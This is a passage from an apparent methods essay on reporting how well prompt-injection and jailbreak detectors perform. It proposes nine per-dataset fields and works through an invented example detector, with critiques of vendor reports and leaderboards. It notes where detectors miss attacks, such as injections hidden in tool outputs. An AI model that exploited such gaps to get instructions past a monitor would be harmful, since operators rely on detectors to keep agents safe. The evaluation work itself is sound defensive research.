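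A combined estimate also makes sense for an operator who knows the mix of attacks. If 90% of the attacks on a mail assistant resembled BIPIA's and 10% resembled those in AgentDojo's first set, Prompt Guard 2 would catch about 16% of them at a 1% FPR. With the proportions reversed, it would catch 63%. Both figures are averages weighted by the mix of attacks in the traffic, not by τ or the sizes of the datasets.

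Differences between detectors can be more stable than their scores. Horizon-Labs caught more injections than the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 on all four datasets, by 9 to 42 points. This is reasonable evidence that Horizon-Labs is better at detecting this kind of attack, although four datasets are too few for a significant Wilcoxon test and the size of the lead is unpredictable.

Separate results are more informative than an average when detectors rank differently across datasets. For example, the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 led the 22M version by 8.5 and 15.2 points on the AgentDojo sets, but trailed it by 2.9 points on τ-bench and 21.3 on BIPIA. The average difference is only 0.1 points, which would make two quite different detectors look interchangeable.

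## What should a per-dataset report contain?

A per-dataset report gives a detector's results separately for each dataset, along with the facts a reader needs to interpret them. Nine fields per dataset are enough to catch most errors that pooled scores hide. The standard that medical researchers use to report the accuracy of a new test is a good model, because they face a similar problem.

### The medical standard

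*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) updated the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, first published in 2003, to a list of 30 items. Researchers must describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it. They must also state whether they fixed the test's cut-off in advance, whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the test's result, and how they handled missing results. The report must include the full table of counts, confidence intervals and sources of funding. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting and with the definition of the disease. A detector's TPR and FPR likewise vary with the setting and with the definition of an attack.

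*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adapts STARD for AI with 18 new or modified items, agreed after a process with over 240 participants. Researchers who follow it also report who annotated the data, how much data they used to develop the test, whether the test data resemble the intended population, and any commercial interests.

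For attack detectors, STARD needs a separate field for the relation between the labels and the detector. The template below includes one. STARD already covers whether the assessors saw the test's result, which catches the most direct form of circularity. But a judge built on the same base model as the detector would pass this check if it had no access to the detector's scores.

A checklist alone doesn't change much. After 2003, studies reported on average only 1.4 more of the STARD items than before. Researchers can also leave lines empty, as in one study's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, which has nothing next to sample size, funding or commercial interests. An empty line could mean that the item doesn't apply, nobody did the work or nobody knows. Every field in a detector report should therefore have an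 answer, even if it is "unknown" or "not done".

### The nine fields

| Field | What to write | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dataset and version | Release, split and any filtering | Different data under one name |
| 2. Counts | Attacks, benign items, groups of near-copies, items without a verdict | Scores that depend on a few items |
| 3. Label source | Person, rule, judge or observed behaviour, and what counts as a hit | Scores that change with the labels |
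| 4. Relation to the detector | Independent, circular or mixed | Credit for repeating a judge's mistakes |
| 5. Training overlap | Share found, and how the search worked | Memorised items |
| 6. Threshold | Its value and the data used to choose it | Tuning on the test items |
| 7. TPR at a fixed FPR | With an interval, plus the TPR and FPR at the threshold in use | Detection gained through false alarms |
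| 8. Within-dataset AUC | The AUC, or "undefined" for a single class | Recognising datasets instead of attacks |
| 9. Score on independent labels | With the number of items | Inflation by circular labels |

The first field should give the dataset's exact revision and split as well as its name. Oblakov and colleagues found that 3.2% of ToxicChat, a set of real chats, overlapped with their guard's training data. But they searched a release with 10,166 rows and scored the guard on a split with 5,083, so the overlap in the scored rows could be higher or lower. Biswas avoids this kind of doubt by recording the exact revision of each dataset when the program loads it.

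The report should give a separate count for each class. One of Oblakov and colleagues' datasets has 999 rows but only 26 benign items, so each false alarm adds almost four percentage points to the FPR. The report should also say how many items are near-copies. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 detection systems on a jailbreak dataset of 6,406 prompts, all made from 720 base prompts. Detectors may also fail to return a verdict for some items. In the largest such gap Oblakov and colleagues report, a guard gave no usable verdict on 421 of 1,709 items, and its score covers only the rest. Compared with counting these items as errors, leaving them out can raise a score but never lower it.

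The choice of labels can greatly change a detector's score. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited intrusion detectors, which monitor a computer's processes, files and network connections for signs of an attack. One detector, MAGIC, had a precision of 0.944 with one published set of labels and less than 0.001 with another, although its alarms were the same. Much of the difference comes from the base rate, because the first set marks 12,852 items in the data as attack items and the second marks 46. Moon and colleagues don't try to settle which set is right.

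The same field should also include the rule for what counts as a hit. Another detector, ThreaTrace, raised 994 alarms, but only seven were on items with an attack label, a precision of 0.7%. Under ThreaTrace's own scoring rule, alarms near a labelled item also count as hits, and its precision is 93.8%.

The fourth field should answer the five questions from the earlier classification of labels. The fifth should say how the researchers searched for overlap with the training data, and if they found none, it should say "none found" rather than "none", because a search can miss overlap. Oblakov and colleagues found that 27.1% of a Russian injection set overlapped with their training data, but only 0.07% of an English set that translates the same attacks. Their search compared texts within one language, so it couldn't find translations.

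An overlap figure also doesn't show how much the score would change without the overlapping items. In another attack set, the overlap was 10.0%, all of it in one category. When Oblakov and colleagues removed that whole category, the guard's TPR fell only from 80.6% to 78.4%. Such rescoring takes little work and is worth adding to the report.

### Where the threshold came from

Researchers can tune a detector on the test set without training on it. Moon and colleagues found that four of nine released intrusion detectors used test labels to choose a threshold or a model version. They then rescored four configurations of a detector using each model's last saved version instead of the one that did best on the test. The score, which combines precision with the share of attack campaigns found, fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order didn't change, so the original scores were adequate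 for ranking but far too high as estimates of performance.

A paper and its code can also differ. MAGIC's paper describes a threshold based on benign data, but the released code sets the threshold to reach a target TPR on the test set.

The number of benign items used to set a threshold also affects how many false alarms a detector produces. If the threshold is the highest score among *N* benign validation items, each benign test item from the same source has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of scoring higher, assuming no ties. With 99 validation items, 10,000 benign test items would produce about 100 false alarms, and with 9,999 validation items they would produce about one. When Moon and colleagues set one detector's threshold on only part of its validation data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

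Detectors are hard to compare when their thresholds come from different sources. *PIDS-Bench* chooses the thresholds of its own detectors on validation data and freezes them, but external detectors keep the thresholds set by their makers, so it compares F1, TPR and FPR only within each group and uses AUC across groups.

### The scores themselves

The seventh field should contain two results. The first is the TPR at a 1% FPR with the threshold reset on each dataset, which shows how well the detector could do there. The second is the TPR and FPR an operator would get using one frozen threshold. For an agent that stops at the first flag, the report should also give the false-alarm rate per task, as Liu does for AgentDojo.

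An interval makes even a small dataset useful. Oblakov and colleagues kept one set of Russian dialogues aside until their guard was final. The guard flagged 40 of its 71 safe replies, an FPR of 56%, compared with 4% on the replies they had used during development. The interval of 45% to 67% is wide but well above 4%. The safe replies were continuations of role-play jailbreaks, so ordinary replies would probably cause fewer false alarms.

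The last field is the only one that may require new human labels. If two people each label the same sample of 400 items and spend two minutes per item, they need only about 27 hours in total. Datasets with independent labels need no extra work. A team without the budget can write "not done" and leave its circular results out of any headline number.

Waibl and colleagues also had to limit their checks. Two of them approved all 1,400 prompts in their content-moderation set. For the matching set of model responses, one author checked 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs, and the team confirmed all 300 benign pairs by hand.

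### A filled example

Sieve and all the figures are invented. The detector was trained on the verdicts of a judge, J. Its makers set the threshold to flag 1% of 5,000 benign chats that are in none of the test datasets. Sieve returned a score for every item. Brackets contain 95% intervals, and the interval for tool outputs accounts for the shared templates.

| | Chats | Tool outputs | Red-team attacks | Emails |
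|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3, test split | 3.0 |
| Attacks | 2,000 | 400, from 20 templates | 300 | 600 |
| Benign items | 2,000 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Label source | Judge J | Replay | Two people | People for a random third, judge J for the rest |
| Relation to Sieve | Circular | Independent | Independent | Mixed |
| Training overlap | 3% | None found | None found | None found |
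| Threshold | 0.83, set in advance | 0.83, set in advance | 0.83, set in advance | 0.83, set in advance |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 96% (95–97%) | 33% (19–51%) | Undefined | 74% (66–80%) |
| TPR at the threshold | 96% (95–97%) | 58% (47–69%) | 71% (66–76%) | 86% (83–89%) |
| FPR at the threshold | 0.9% | 6.0% | Undefined | 3.0% |
| Within-dataset AUC | 0.998 | 0.90 | Undefined | 0.98 |
| Items with independent labels | 400, random sample | All | All | 600 |
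| TPR on those items | 88% (82–92%) | 58% (47–69%) | 71% (66–76%) | 81% (75–86%) |
| FPR on those items | 13% | 6.0% | Undefined | 5.9% |
| AUC on those items | 0.92 | 0.90 | Undefined | 0.96 |

The table supports this summary: "At one threshold set in advance, and counting only independent labels, Sieve caught 58% to 88% of attacks, lowest on tool outputs and highest on chats, and flagged 6% to 13% of benign items."

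The table doesn't support the claim that Sieve catches 87% of attacks with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 2.4%. Both numbers are correct for the pooled data (Sieve flagged 2,881 of 3,300 attacks and 90 of 3,800 benign items), but 61% of the attacks come from the chats, where the labels come from the judge that trained Sieve. Sieve's FPR on chats is the lowest in the table (0.9%) by those labels but the highest (13%) by human labels.

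Sieve's AUC is nearly the same on chats (0.92) and tool outputs (0.90), so the table also doesn't show that Sieve is better at detecting attacks in chats. Its TPR is 30 points higher on chats, but it raises many more false alarms there.

### Rules for a headline number

Press releases and product pages will quote one number whatever the report recommends, so the report should supply a good one. Three rules keep it honest:

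1. State the weights. A reader should be able to recalculate the number from the table.
2. Never merge circular with independent results. If a dataset's labels are circular or mixed, use only its independently labelled items.
3. Give the range and name the worst dataset next to the number.

Sieve's headline result could then read "Sieve caught 74% of attacks and flagged 8% of benign items, using independent labels and weighting each dataset equally. TPR ranged from 58% on tool outputs to 88% on chats." An operator who expects 70% of attacks in tool outputs and 30% in emails can use the same table to calculate a TPR of 65%.

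Buyers who have to choose one product need a ranking, but it should be a ranking for their own use. Waibl and colleagues publish separate leaderboards for content moderation, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and decline to combine detection, false alarms, speed and cost into one score. A single ranking would mislead at least some buyers, because the type of detector that did best varied by task. On content moderation, the best specialised detectors matched the best general-purpose models. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had the higher median TPR on three of four datasets, and on prompt injection the two best specialised detectors led.

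A combined score can also be low because a specialised detector fails at tasks it wasn't built for. Oblakov and colleagues rank detectors by the geometric mean of nineteen group scores, most of them for harmful content, and this mean falls sharply if any one score is close to zero. With eighteen groups at 0.80 and one at 0.001, it is 0.56. The 22M-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, which detects jailbreaks and injections, comes last with a score below 0.0001, which is almost no help in judging how well it detects injections.

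### What developers and leaderboards report now

*Gate AI*, a vendor's report on 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 items, already fills in many of the nine fields. It gives a size and an interval for each dataset. The vendor uses one threshold for all of them, so it can't raise a dataset's headline score by tuning the threshold to that dataset. A second run puts all near-copies of a prompt in either training or testing, to check whether they inflate the score. The report also lists what the vendor didn't test, including attackers who adapt to the detector.

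But some of the vendor's choices favour its own product. In the main results, the detector was trained on other items from the same benchmarks it was tested on, an advantage its competitors may not have had. The vendor treats competitors' tests of their own products as upper bounds, and by that standard its own results are upper bounds too. The report is also inconsistent about whether the vendor chose the main threshold using the predictions being scored or separate validation data. This probably makes little difference to the results, because a single threshold was used for over 12,000 items, but a reader should be able to tell which is true.

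The pooled F1 of 97.4% is less impressive given that about 73% of the items are attacks, because a rule that flags everything would get an F1 of 84.4%. The lowest F1 on a single dataset is 74.6%, on ILION-Bench, a set of role-playing prompts. The pooled false positive rate is 1.0%, but the rate on NotInject is 2.7%.

*Gate AI* also illustrates the objection that long tables invite selective quotation. Its summary lists the detector's eight first places, three second places and one third place, but omits a fourth, a fifth and a seventh place, the last of them on BIPIA. Readers can notice the omission because the paper also includes the full table. Requiring the headline to include the detector's result on its worst dataset would make such omissions less useful.

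HiveTrace, which makes the guard that Oblakov and colleagues describe, runs a public leaderboard of guard models. It plots each model by its average FPR and its average share of missed attacks (one minus the TPR), with equal weight for every dataset in a group. HiveTrace publishes no intervals or sample sizes with the leaderboard, and warns on its methods page that small differences in rank may therefore be insignificant. Oblakov and colleagues' results support this warning. On their combined score, which is of the same kind, third and fourth place are only 0.0012 apart. Three training runs of HiveTrace's guard varied by about 0.011 on one of their test sets, roughly nine times that gap.

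The averages also combine very different results. The guard's pooled FPR over the paper's datasets is 26.8%, but its FPR on individual datasets ranges from 1.6% on ordinary Russian requests to 92.1% on a set of Russian responses. Most guards did badly on the response set (the median FPR was 90.5%), so its labels or its definition of harm may be partly responsible.

BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O, instead groups results by two properties of the prompts: the severity of the harm and the sophistication of the attack (*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, 2025). This distinguishes a detector that misses plainly worded harmful requests from one that misses disguised ones, even if their average scores are equal. The grouping complements the nine fields but can't replace them, because a group such as severe harm with sophisticated attacks can still mix items with different kinds of labels.

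BELLS-O gives a 95% interval for every rate on its leaderboard. To guard against circular labels, Waibl and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the synthetic test items so that detectors couldn't recognise the style of the model that originally wrote them. The rewriting model was not one of the systems under test.

The last objection is that publishing a detector's weak spots helps attackers. Attackers who read Sieve's table would learn to hide their instructions in tool outputs. If a detector's weights are public, publishing its results gives attackers little extra help, because anyone can run the same test, as Liu did with fifteen such detectors. The concern is more serious for a closed product, though attackers can often probe that too.

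A report can publish the rates without publishing the attacks. Waibl and colleagues release their datasets only to people who apply for access. Oblakov and colleagues keep their evaluation sets internal, which protects the prompts but prevents outsiders from checking the Russian results. Restricted access seems the better compromise. Operators also need to know a detector's weak spots to protect themselves. An operator who knows that Sieve misses 42% of injections in tool outputs can require a person to confirm every payment.
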